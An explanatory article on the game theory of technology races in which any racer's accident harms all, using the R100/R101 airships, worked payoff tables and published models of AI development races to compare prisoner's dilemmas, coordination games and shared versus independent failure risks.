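# Racing When Either Side's Mistakes Harm Both: Incentives for Speed and the Sharing of Safety Knowledge

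## What is a race with shared failure costs?

A race with shared failure costs is a competition to reach a goal first in which haste makes accidents more likely and any racer's accident harms them all. The racers may be firms, laboratories or states. Economists and political scientists who model such races mostly have artificial intelligence (AI) or weapons in mind, but the structure does not depend on the technology. They want to know whether fear of the common loss slows the racers down, and what happens when one racer learns how to make the work safer and tells the others.

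A British aviation project of the 1920s had this structure. In 1924 the government commissioned two giant passenger airships, R100 from a subsidiary of the armaments firm Vickers and R101 from the state's own Royal Airship Works. According to HistoryNet, comparing them would show whether the "capitalist" or the "socialist" approach worked better, and the government could then decide whether and how to build more. R100 flew to Canada and back in the summer of 1930. R101 left for India that October. *Flight Testing the Titanic* (Gratton, 2014) recounts that R101's captain had planned a 24-hour endurance flight followed by a full structural inspection, but the rebuilt airship flew for less than 17 hours and nobody inspected it afterwards. It crashed in France, and the fire killed 48 of the 54 people on board. The crash effectively ended all large airship development in Britain. R100's builders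 had no part in the accident, but the government grounded their ship too and sold it for scrap the following year.

The case does not fit the idea of a race neatly. Much of the haste came from the air minister, Lord Thomson, who had strong political reasons to reach India on schedule. Nevil Shute Norway, an engineer on R100 and later a novelist, argued that R100's success in Canada left R101's team to choose between flying to India and admitting defeat, but Airships Online's *R.100* reports that recent research contradicts his picture of rivalry between the design teams. It is much clearer that the teams shared the loss, because R101's accident ended both projects, although the Great Depression also influenced the cabinet's decision to give up airships in 1931.

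### Players, payoffs and equilibria

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on each other, can describe such cases. A game has players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for each player. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if either causes a disaster. Because e is between 0 and 1, each state prefers winning to losing, and losing to a disaster.

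A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A dominant strategy is a best response to everything the other player might do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

In an example from *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003), two airlines each decide whether to pay for a system that screens baggage for bombs. An airline without the system risks loading a bomb that destroys its own plane, or one that is transferred to the other airline and destroys that airline's plane. Suppose that each of those risks is 20%, a trip earns 100 and a lost plane costs 100. The real risks are far lower, but 20% makes the arithmetic easy. The table gives one airline's expected payoff at two possible prices for the system.

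| This airline's choice | Other airline screens | Other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| Screens, at a cost of 25 | 75 | 55 |
| Screens, at a cost of 18 | 82 | 62 |
| Does not screen | 80 | 64 |

If screening costs 25, each airline does better without it, whether the other airline screens (80 against 75) or not (64 against 55). Neither therefore screens, and each ends up with 64, although each would have had 75 if both had screened. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a dominant strategy and the result is worse for both than another possible outcome.

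If screening costs 18, an airline's best choice depends on what the other airline does. Screening is better if the other screens (82 against 80) and worse if it does not (62 against 64), so the game has two equilibria, one where both screen and one where neither does. This is a coordination game, in which each player wants to match the other. It calls for a different remedy from a prisoner's dilemma, where an unenforced promise to be careful does little because each side gains by breaking it. In a coordination game, a player who is confident that the other will be careful wants to be careful too.

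A dominant strategy does not always create a dilemma. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how language models play a simulated AI race, uses a game in which an unsafe company earns 2.4 in a round against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, while a safe company earns 1.0 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. Unsafe development dominates, but two unsafe companies also earn twice as much as two safe ones, so within the round neither would do better if both were safe. The harm comes later, through a risk of disaster that grows with every unsafe round. The effect of that risk on the race depends on who bears it.

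### Who bears a failure

In that game, each company bears its own risk. A company that finishes behind never faces the disaster draw, even if it was reckless, and keeps what it earned along the way. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of a race for AI supremacy, also makes the risk "personal for UNSAFE players".

Private risk of this kind does not make racers as careful as their own interests require. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of the race in which a reckless racer works s times as fast as a careful one and loses everything with probability p. When the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, two reckless racers do better than two careful ones as long as (1 − p) × s is greater than 1. If recklessness makes a racer one and a half times as fast, that holds for any risk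 below about 33%. But a reckless racer paired with a careful one takes the whole prize. In a population that copies the more successful strategy, this added incentive makes recklessness spread at any risk below 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78% at the same speed. Between 33% and 78%, the racers would all be better off careful, but competition for the prize alone is enough to make them reckless.

A failure can also harm everyone, but only through the winner's product. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a well-known model of this kind by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a disaster wipes out every firm's payoff. The probability of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety, so a loser's carelessness harms nobody.

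In the strict sense, a race with shared failure costs is one in which any competitor's accident harms everyone. Stafford and colleagues recall an extreme example from 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear bomb might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air, which would have been a disaster for every country, whichever one set off the bomb. The calculation later proved flawed, but the physicists kept worrying until the first test in 1945. They carried out the test anyway, in a programme that fear of a German bomb had helped drive.

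When failure costs are shared, a careful racer is harmed by a reckless rival's accident, whereas it could only gain from that accident if failures were private. Its own care cannot protect it, so it has a reason to hurry: winning ends the race before the rival can cause an accident. Stafford and colleagues include this motive in their model.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models shared harm in the same way, but the danger comes from the most advanced capability in existence rather than from separate accidents at each firm. So a firm that trails its rival adds no risk until it takes the lead.

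### Losses that add up and disasters that end the race

In 1921, nine years before R101 was lost, another British airship, R38, broke up in a turn over the river Humber. The authorities responded by requiring much stronger structures, and the designers of both R100 and R101 worked to the new standard. Britain kept building airships after the loss of R38, but the loss of R101 ended the work.

Losses of the first sort are additive. Each accident does some harm, but the race goes on, and the racers can learn from what went wrong. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a technology race along these lines. New discoveries bring benefits, but some turn out to harm all the competitors when first deployed, and the race for a larger milestone continues regardless. The cyberweapons that criminals have stolen from the US government and used are a fair real example, since they made the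 United States and everyone else a little less safe without stopping anybody from building more.

A terminal disaster happens at most once and destroys the prize. In the model by Stafford and colleagues it ends the game, and in Fudenberg and Koh's it permanently ends both firms' profits. If the chance of terminal disaster is 5% each year, the chance of avoiding one for ten years is about 60% (0.95^10). A racer that expects large profits in the tenth year must therefore discount them by about 40%, whereas an additive accident would subtract its own cost but leave those profits intact.

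The difference also affects how much a player's own care is worth. In the airline example, if the rival screens, an airline gains 20 from screening, before the cost of the system, because screening removes a 20% chance of losing 100. If the rival does not screen, the gain is only 16, because one time in five a bomb from the rival would have destroyed the plane anyway. This gap produces two equilibria when the system costs 18. If losses added up, screening would be worth 20 in either case, and each airline could decide without considering the other.

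When a disaster can happen only once, other people's carelessness reduces the value of one's own care. The effect is slight with two players and small risks. A 1% danger from the rival, for example, reduces that value by 1%. The effect becomes serious when the dangers are large or many players are careless. Heal and Kunreuther's starkest case is a computer network in which a virus that enters through any machine can damage all of them. If none of the other machines is protected, the incentive to protect one's own shrinks towards zero as the network grows.

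### Safety knowledge and capability knowledge

Safety knowledge lowers the chance of failure at a given level of capability. One example is the permissive action link, a device that blocks the detonation of a nuclear weapon unless the operator enters a code. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes how the United States shared basic designs for the device with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both sides stood to gain from preventing an accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

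Capability knowledge, such as how to build a bigger warhead, makes a racer faster or its product more powerful. Knowing how to build a permissive action link, which prevents unauthorized use of a warhead, doesn't count because the link doesn't make the warhead more powerful.

Some knowledge improves both safety and performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. A laboratory that publishes such a method helps its rivals make their products better as well as safer.

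A team can also have safety knowledge without using it. Both airship teams knew that petrol vapour catches fire more easily than heavy oil, especially in the tropics, and both at first planned to use diesel engines. R100's designers switched to petrol engines, which weighed about 10 tons, while the Air Ministry kept R101's diesels, which weighed about 20 tons. The lighter engines gave R100 more lift but added a fire risk, so its long demonstration flight went to Canada instead of India. This is a safety-performance tradeoff, a choice between a version more likely to win and one less likely to cause a disaster. Both teams also received results from a shared research programme, in which an older airship, R33, flew about 800 hours of tests, but R101 still left for India without its inspection.

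The formal models treat knowledge in two ways. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, each state has a single stock of knowledge and can use any new insight for speed or safety. A state at the second level of knowledge can deploy the second-level version of the technology at a high risk of disaster, or the less capable first-level version at a lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh model safety separately from capability. Each firm chooses how fast to advance its own capability, but safety rises at a steady rate that neither firm controls, and danger begins when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety can support. The single stock suits a laboratory that learns about safety by building the product, while the separate safety level suits research and institutions that develop outside the racing firms.

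### Patent races and accident law

These models grew out of two lines of work. The first is the economics of patent races. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) studied firms that spend money on research hoping to be first to an invention. In this kind of model, a firm's spending determines its rate of discovery, and its chance of winning is its share of all the firms' combined rate, so a firm with twice the rate of its only rival wins two times out of three. Later economists, among them Harris and Vickers in the 1980s, let firms watch each other's progress and showed how a firm that falls behind can become discouraged. Stafford and colleagues point out that much of this literature focuses on waste, since the losers spend heavily on research and win nothing. In these models, no firm's research can ruin the others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds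 on this work and adds that danger.

The other precursor is the economic analysis of accident law, which has shared harm but no prize. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics' *liability for accidents* (2008) summarises the standard model, in which the probability of an accident depends on how much care both the injurer and the victim take. Brown's main results, proved in 1973, show that if courts set the required level of care correctly, any of several negligence rules leads both parties to take the right amount. This remedy is hard to apply to a race, because no court can make rival states pay and a terminal disaster may leave nobody to sue. Taking care also requires a greater sacrifice in a race, because slowing down may lose a racer the prize, whereas it delays a driver by only a few minutes.

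In a model with both a prize for winning and a disaster that harms every racer, the prize gives each racer a reason to speed up and the disaster gives each a reason to slow down. Which incentive is stronger depends on the size of the prize, the size of the loss and how much haste raises the chance of disaster.

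## When does a shared cost of failure stop two rivals from racing?

Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 10, and each chooses to go fast or slow without knowing what the other will choose. If they move at the same speed, they split the prize evenly. If only one goes fast, it takes the whole prize. Going slow is safe, but each rival that goes fast has an independent probability p of causing a disaster. A disaster destroys the prize, and each rival loses 20, whoever caused it.

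Two slow racers get 5 each. A lone fast racer wins 10 with probability 1 − p and loses 20 with probability p, so it expects 10 − 30p. Its slow rival wins nothing and still loses 20 if the fast racer fails, so it expects −20p. Two fast racers both avoid causing a disaster with probability (1 − p)². They get 5 each if they do and lose 20 each otherwise, so each expects 25(1 − p)² − 20.

Going fast is better than going slow against a slow rival if 10 − 30p is more than 5, or p is below 1/6. It is better against a fast rival if 25(1 − p)² − 20 is more than −20p. Adding 20 to both sides and dividing by 1 − p gives 25(1 − p) > 20, so p must be below 1/5. For any prize V and shared loss L, the threshold for p is (V/2)/(V + L) against a slow rival and (V/2)/(V/2 + L) against a fast one.

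With a 10% risk, this two-speed game has the payoffs below. The first number in each cell belongs to the racer choosing the row.

| p = 0.10 | Rival slow | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5, 5 | −2, 7 |
| Fast | 7, −2 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Each racer does better by going fast, whatever the rival does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if the rival does not go fast, and 0.25 instead of −2 if the rival does. Both therefore go fast, and each gets 0.25 instead of the 5 it would get if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the game remains one at any risk below 1/6.

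| p = 0.18 | Rival slow | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5, 5 | −3.6, 4.6 |
| Fast | 4.6, −3.6 | −3.19, −3.19 |

At 18%, each racer does best by matching the rival's speed. A racer facing a slow rival gets 5 by going slow and 4.6 by going fast, while a racer facing a fast rival loses slightly less by going fast too. Matching is the best choice anywhere between 1/6 and 1/5, which makes the game a coordination game in that range.

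When the risk is above 1/5, going slow is dominant. At a 25% risk, for example, a racer whose rival goes slow expects 2.5 from going fast and 5 from going slow. If the rival goes fast, the racer expects −5.94 from going fast and −5 from going slow. The shared harm stops the race without trust or agreement only in this range.

### Why a fast rival makes a racer bolder

The two thresholds differ because a racer has more to lose when its rival is slow. If it stays slow too, it can count on 5, its half of the prize. Going fast might gain it another 5, but in a disaster it would lose that half and a further 20, so it risks 25 to gain 5. If the rival is fast, a racer that stays slow gets no prize. (If the rival causes a disaster anyway, the racer's choice makes no difference.) Going fast might gain it 5, and it risks only 20, so it accepts a higher chance of disaster than it would against a slow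 rival.

In the middle region, a racer's better choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to go slow. When the danger is 18%, going slow is better only if the racer thinks that likelihood is at least 51%. The required confidence falls quickly as the danger rises, from 86% at a danger of 17% to 22% at 19%. So two racers who know that mutual restraint is an equilibrium may still race, especially near the lower threshold, where a little doubt about the rival is enough to make racing the better choice.

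A larger shared loss lowers both thresholds, but never to zero. If a disaster costs 100, they fall to about 4.5% and 4.8%. They also move closer together, because the 5 that a racer already has is small compared with a loss of 100. If a disaster costs only 5, the middle region runs from 33% to 50%.

### Accidents that add up

The middle region disappears if losses are additive. Suppose each racer loses 20 for every accident, but the prize stays intact. Going fast then gains a racer 5 whether its rival is slow (its share of the prize rises from half to all) or fast (from nothing to half). It also adds an expected loss of 20p in either case. Both thresholds therefore become pL = V/2, a risk of 25% here. At 18%, two fast racers expect −2.2 each, while a lone fast racer expects 6.4 and its rival −3.6. The race is still a prisoner's dilemma at this risk, whereas a terminal disaster would have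 made restraint an equilibrium.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) finds the same contrast in a game about AI systems that design their own successors. Each of two parties decides whether to press a button that starts such a process. The presser gains 1, and each party suffers expected damage r. If the damage from two processes adds up, pressing is dominant when r is below 1 and refraining is dominant when r is above 1, so a coordination game never arises.

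Conitzer then considers the opposite extreme, in which these processes either always end in catastrophe or never do, so a second one adds no danger. If r is 3/2, each party should do what it expects the other to do. If the other presses, the risk is there anyway, so the party may as well press too and have the benefit. He compares this to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if living there alone, but once one has lit some, the other is no safer for abstaining.

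Habit is Conitzer's best explanation for why anyone would end up in that game's bad equilibrium when doing nothing is the obvious starting point. The neighbours have always lit tiny candles without harm, and they keep lighting candles after the shops start selling only very large ones. He suspects that AI companies may be in a similar position, because each is used to the others pushing ahead.

Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies between his two extremes, as the two-speed game does. In that game, a second fast racer makes disaster more likely, but adds less risk than the first. Because the second racer still adds some risk, restraint becomes dominant once r is large enough, whereas in Conitzer's flammable house it never does, however large r is.

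### How wide the middle region is in published models

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows the same limit. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace people at most or all economically and militarily important mental work. In the paper's model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The winner gets A, the loser gets B, and both bear a cost c if either accelerates. A country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating one with probability x, which is less than one half.

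Accelerating against a baseline rival is therefore worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if this exceeds c. Suppose that winning is worth 10 more than losing and that a baseline country wins one time in five against an accelerating rival. Accelerating is then worth 3, so any shared cost above 3 turns the dilemma into a coordination game. Raising c further does not change this. The shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival has accelerated cannot avoid it and does better to accelerate too.

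Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a level of danger at which pausing is dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does, but that level is very high. In their model, two states either race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in almost every field, or pause to make it safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. When the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that pausing is the better response to a rival that pauses once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Pausing is the better response to a rival that races only if a catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad.

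The gap is so wide because only the winner's precautions count in this model, and a state that pauses while its rival races has an 18% chance of winning, so its precautions would usually have no effect. If the uncertainty about the technology doubles, speed has less influence on who wins, and the two figures drop to about 0.8 and 2.2. Fudenberg and Koh also find three regimes in a model where firms can change speed at any moment. Racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and both are equilibria in between.

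In all of these models, mutual restraint is stable if a failure by either side would do enough harm to both. The models differ on whether the prospect of that harm can also make one side hold back when its rival is racing, which depends on how much danger a second racer adds.

### Too little restraint

Even where the shared cost discourages going fast, it does so less than would be best for the two racers together. In the two-speed game, their payoffs add up to 10 if both go slow, 10 − 50p if one goes fast, and 50(1 − p)² − 40 if both do. The last two sums are below 10 at any positive p. Going fast can shift the prize from one racer to the other but cannot enlarge it, so the pair gains nothing in return for the risk. Yet each racer on its own prefers to go fast at any risk up to 1/6.

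Racing can leave both sides worse off than if there had been no race. Once each side's risk of causing a disaster exceeds about 10.6%, two fast racers expect to lose more than they win. At 16%, they face a 29% chance of disaster and an expected loss of 2.36 each, but going fast is still the dominant strategy.

This conclusion depends on the prize being fixed. In Conitzer's game, pressing the button creates new value. If r is only 1/4, two parties that both press it get 1/2 each, but they get nothing if both refrain. If speed brings a useful technology sooner, as well as determining who owns it, some haste may be worth the risk.

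### When a racer takes its rival's haste for granted

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) concludes that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the decision to race. In his model, the first player to deploy AGI takes nearly everything, and a failure harms both players by the same amount, D. The expected harm is the same for the player that deploys and the player that watches its rival deploy, so it cancels out when Tan compares their payoffs.

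Suppose that deployment costs 1 and is 90% likely to be safe, and that a disaster would cost each player 20. With a prize of 2, the player that deploys expects −1.2 and the other expects −2, so each would rather be the one to deploy. Deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize exceeds about 3.3. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". Here it covers prizes from about 1.1 to 3.3, and a worse disaster would widen it.

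The two-speed game gives the same result if a racer believes that holding back would only let its rival go fast instead. The racer then compares a payoff of 10 − 30p from going fast with −20p from holding back, and prefers to go fast unless failure is certain.

Tan's result depends on each player believing that the other will accelerate. His model describes a race already under way, while the one by Abraham and colleagues concerns choices made before a race begins. If both players could still wait and get nothing, a player in the suicide region would lose by deploying alone, so waiting together would also be an equilibrium. The cancellation therefore applies to racers who already expect each other to accelerate, and doesn't show that a shared cost fails to deter racers who think the other might wait.

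### Grace's three races

People who argue about AI policy often describe AI development as an arms race. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, tested that description with three games. In her arms race, each player has property worth 10 and can build weapons at a cost of 1. If only one player builds, it takes everything the other has. In the "suicide race", both players lose all their property if either one builds. In the "safety-or-suicide race", building by either player creates a 50% chance of that loss, and otherwise the rules of the arms race apply. Its payoffs are therefore halfway between those of the other two games.

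| Game | Neither builds | Both build | Only one builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 each | −1 each | 9 for the builder, −10 for the other |
| Suicide race | 0 each | −11 each | −11 for the builder, −10 for the other |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 each | −6 each | −1 for the builder, −10 for the other |

Building is the dominant strategy in the arms race. In the suicide race it is always a mistake, because a player that builds pays 1 to destroy its own property, whatever its rival does. The safety-or-suicide race is a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching its rival. A player gets 0 by refraining and −1 by building if its rival refrains, but −10 by refraining and −6 by building if its rival builds.

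Grace notes that a very low chance of destruction would bring back the arms race, and a very high chance would bring back the suicide race. Her rules put the boundaries at 45% and 90%, so the coordination game covers a much wider range of probabilities than it does in the two-speed game. This is partly because a second builder adds no danger, and partly because a player who refrains while its rival builds loses all 10 whether the rival succeeds or fails, so it has very little left to protect.

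She made up the numbers, as she says, so they don't indicate how dangerous AI is. But they show that a large chance of shared ruin can turn an arms race into a different game. Whether AI development has reached that point depends on disputed estimates.

### Is AI development an arms race in its incentives?

The case for racing usually takes the form of a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that no arms-control agreement would hold in a tight race to superintelligence, because breaking out of it would be too easy and too rewarding. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is a poor model, because a country can keep nuclear weapons without firing them and can retaliate if attacked, but has already lost once its rival switches on a well-controlled superintelligence. Ash concluded that deterrence could work only if the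 chance of doom were well above 50%.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay that quotes both men, responds with a model in which victory is worth W, defeat −W, and doom −D. A side that builds alone expects to gain only if the chance of doom is below W/(W + D). Ash's figure of 50% is therefore right if doom is as bad as victory is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of doom reaches 10%, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both publicly given probabilities at least that high.

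Estimating the ratio of D to W is harder than doing the algebra. One reader of the essay pointed out that the leader of an AI company might see winning as a chance to escape death from old age, which could make W very large for that person. The model also allows only the winner's system to cause doom. The essay's author accepts that if a loser's system could cause it too, restraint could become dominant over a range of high risks, as it does in the two-speed game.

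Grace reports that her friends often argue for racing even when there is only a small chance of surviving, if the other side will build powerful AI anyway and the future would be somewhat better if our side won. Their reason is that a great deal depends on who wins in the few cases where anyone survives. Grace answered that any humans with vast intelligence at their disposal might create a similarly good future, and that safety work could protect the rival as well. Her friends doubted that the rival would use the safety research, and feared that a victorious rival might permanently commit the world to badly chosen values. She then built a spreadsheet, in which the best speed depended on many uncertain inputs.

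The reply partly holds up in her own safety-or-suicide race. Against a rival that is certain to build, building is the better choice even with an 85% chance of doom (a payoff of −9.5 against −10). If a player dislikes the rival's values so much that the rival's victory is worth −20 to it instead of −10, building remains the better choice up to a 95% chance of doom. This dislike doesn't change what a player gets by building alone, so mutual restraint still becomes an equilibrium at a 45% chance of doom. But it does raise how sure a player must be that its rival will refrain before it should refrain too, from 80% to 90% when the chance of doom is 50%.

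So the reply is sound if the rival really will build regardless, but it assumes this from the start. Distrust of a rival's competence works in a similar way. Tan shows that a player who considers itself the safer of the two has an extra motive to deploy first, equal to D, the harm from a disaster, times the difference between the two chances of success. If the harm is 20, and a player rates its own chance of success at 90% and its rival's at 80%, the extra motive is 2. It grows with the size of the disaster, so the players most afraid of catastrophe may be the most eager to deploy first. Each player may believe it is the safer one, although at most one of them can be right.

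In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumption behind racing, that superintelligence would let one state overpower any other, also gives states reasons not to race. A technology that strong could destroy the state that built it if that state lost control, and rivals might go to war to prevent its completion. In the two-speed game, increasing the prize and the loss in proportion does not change either threshold. But the argument for racing also implies a higher p, since only very rapid progress could give such an advantage, and rapid progress is hardest to control. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which they would race only if they believed that others would. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a state that hurries because it expects a race may help cause one.

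Companies and governments are hurrying, and say so, but Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Chess champions who play aggressive chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers are playing badly, however hard they try. Grace also compares the situation to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The fact that other cities are doing this does not give a city a reason to want the biggest horse in its own square.

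Readers of *AI as a Trojan horse race* objected that the image leaves out the shared harm. A rival's uncontrolled AI would endanger everyone, whereas a city that refuses its horse is safe from the soldiers in its neighbour's. One reader suggested putting all the competitors inside the same walls, pulling horses into different districts. Grace had used a more fitting image in a 2023 article for TIME, where a crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person knows that sprinting may break the ice under everyone, but considers it because Bob might sprint less carefully. Bob's haste can drown even a cautious person, but a second sprinter makes the ice more likely to break.

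Since September 2026, leaders of the main American AI companies have spoken in favour of slowing down together. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Amodei called for development to slow so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk soon voiced support. These statements fit a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma equally well, because in both games each side would rather see everyone slow down than everyone race. Only what a company did once it was confident that its rivals had slowed would show which game it was in.

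## Does it matter whose mistakes count and whether they coincide?

The two-speed game assumes that either racer can cause a disaster by going fast, and that one racer's failure doesn't change the probability of the other's. Some published models drop one of these assumptions, which changes the racers' incentives.

### When only the winner can cause a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models an AI race in which each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster.

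Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.7, while its rival has a capability of 0.6 and chooses 0.3. Subtracting safety from capability gives scores of 0.2 and 0.3, so the less capable team wins by choosing a lower safety level. The chance of disaster is then 70%, and the losing team's 30% risk has no effect.

A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

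In the simplest version, two teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and μ, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s to the team, because the AI works with probability s whoever builds it. Lowering safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens half the time. The expected gain and loss balance at s = μ/(2e), or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. A larger μ makes the teams safer, because capability then affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

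Losers cannot cause a disaster in this model because they never finish. Armstrong and colleagues point out in a footnote that a team has won if it gets a disastrous AI first by taking fewer precautions. This is a reasonable assumption if the technology is harmless until it is complete and the first completion ends the race. It leaves out accidents during development and accidents at a team that carries on after losing.

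Biological weapons research doesn't fit the model because the risk of an accident grows with the amount of work each side does, whether it wins or loses. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of anthrax that escaped from a Soviet laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed people in the city. The leak did not depend on the Soviet Union being ahead of anyone. The paper also cites an estimate of about one accidental infection for every 100 person-years of work in high-containment laboratories.

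### When the loser's safety counts too

Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the 2013 model to include the loser. They replaced the teams with two states and added some luck, so that the state with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. They then made the chance of avoiding disaster a weighted average of the two safety levels:

overall safety = γ × (winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety)

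The weight γ runs from 1/2, where both states count equally, to 1, where only the winner counts, as in the original model. In the example above, the winner's safety was 0.3 and the loser's was 0.7. If both count equally, overall safety is 0.5 instead of 0.3, so the loser's caution makes that race less dangerous.

But the states also change their behaviour. A state that wins gets the full benefit of its own caution when only the winner's mistakes count, but only half of that benefit when both sides' mistakes count equally. In the second case, its caution also gives some protection if it loses, but this protects the rival's success, which is worth only 1 − e to the losing state. A state's caution is therefore worth γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e) times as much to it as when only the winner's mistakes count. That factor is 1 if there is no enmity and falls to γ if enmity is complete.

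If neither state knows its capability, the safety level each chooses falls by the same factor. With μ = 1, complete enmity and no luck, it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 as γ goes from 1 to 1/2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, called it a moral hazard effect, after the economists' term for carelessness by people who do not bear all the harm it causes. The draft illustrates the effect by contrasting cutting carbon emissions, which each country is tempted to leave to others, with building a dyke. The published paper uses air pollution as a similar example. Countries have cut their sulphur emissions much more than their nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985, and the paper attributes this to a country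 keeping a larger share of the benefit when it cuts sulphur.

If the states know their own capabilities, the danger can rise for a second reason. Losers tend to be the less capable states, which have usually cut more corners, so giving weight to the loser's mistakes adds more risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a selection effect. In their simulations with an enmity of 0.9, the chance of disaster rose steadily as the loser's weight increased, whatever the states knew about each other's capability.

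### An average is not a pair of independent accidents

The weighted average does not apply when each racer can cause a separate disaster. If one racer is 90% safe, the other is 70% safe, and their failures are independent, the chance that both avoid disaster is only 63% (0.9 × 0.7), while an equally weighted average gives 80%.

The choice of formula also affects how careful the racers are. In the average, the winner's weight falls as the loser's rises. With independent failures, a racer's own caution counts in full whether it wins or loses. If overall safety is the product of the two safety levels, the version with two teams, unknown capabilities and no luck gives s = μ(2 − e)/(2e), again capped at 1. The table compares the three rules for μ = 1. Each cell gives the safety level both racers choose, then the chance of disaster.

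| Whose safety counts | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.8 | Enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's | 0.50, 50% | 0.63, 38% | 0.83, 17% |
| Equal average of both | 0.25, 75% | 0.38, 63% | 0.58, 42% |
| Both, failing independently | 0.50, 75% | 0.75, 44% | 1.00, 0% |

Under complete enmity, the average rule and the independent rule give the same chance of disaster for different reasons. Compared with when only the winner's mistakes count, each racer is more careless under the average rule. Under the independent rule, each is equally careful, but either can fail. At an enmity of 0.6, both racers choose complete safety because they can fail even if they lose.

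So the moral hazard effect applies when the racers' precautions are averaged into one level of safety, which dilutes each racer's contribution. When each racer runs its own separate risk, letting losers cause disasters can make the race more or less dangerous, depending on how much the racers mind losing to each other.

### When fast racers fail together

Failures need not be independent either. In Conitzer's flammable duplex, a second neighbour's candles add no danger once the first neighbour has lit some. Teller's fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere was similar, since either every country's bomb of that kind could have done it or none could.

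In the two-speed game, failures that always coincide make a large difference to a racer whose rival is going fast. The table gives that racer's expected payoffs when the risk is 18%.

| p = 0.18, rival fast | Independent failures | Failures that always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Racer goes slow | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| Racer goes fast | −3.19 | 0.5 |
| Chance of disaster if both go fast | 33% | 18% |

If failures coincide, the racer faces an 18% chance of disaster whatever it does. Going fast gives it half the prize the other 82% of the time, for a gain of 4.1. If failures are independent, the gain is only 0.41, because the extra risk offsets most of the benefit.

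Racing against a fast rival is therefore the better choice at any risk below 100%, and mutual racing is always an equilibrium. Against a slow rival, the calculation does not change because only one racer can fail, so mutual restraint is still an equilibrium when the risk is above 1/6. But mutual restraint requires much more trust. At a risk of 18%, a racer should go slow only if it is at least 91% sure that its rival will too, compared with 51% when failures are independent.

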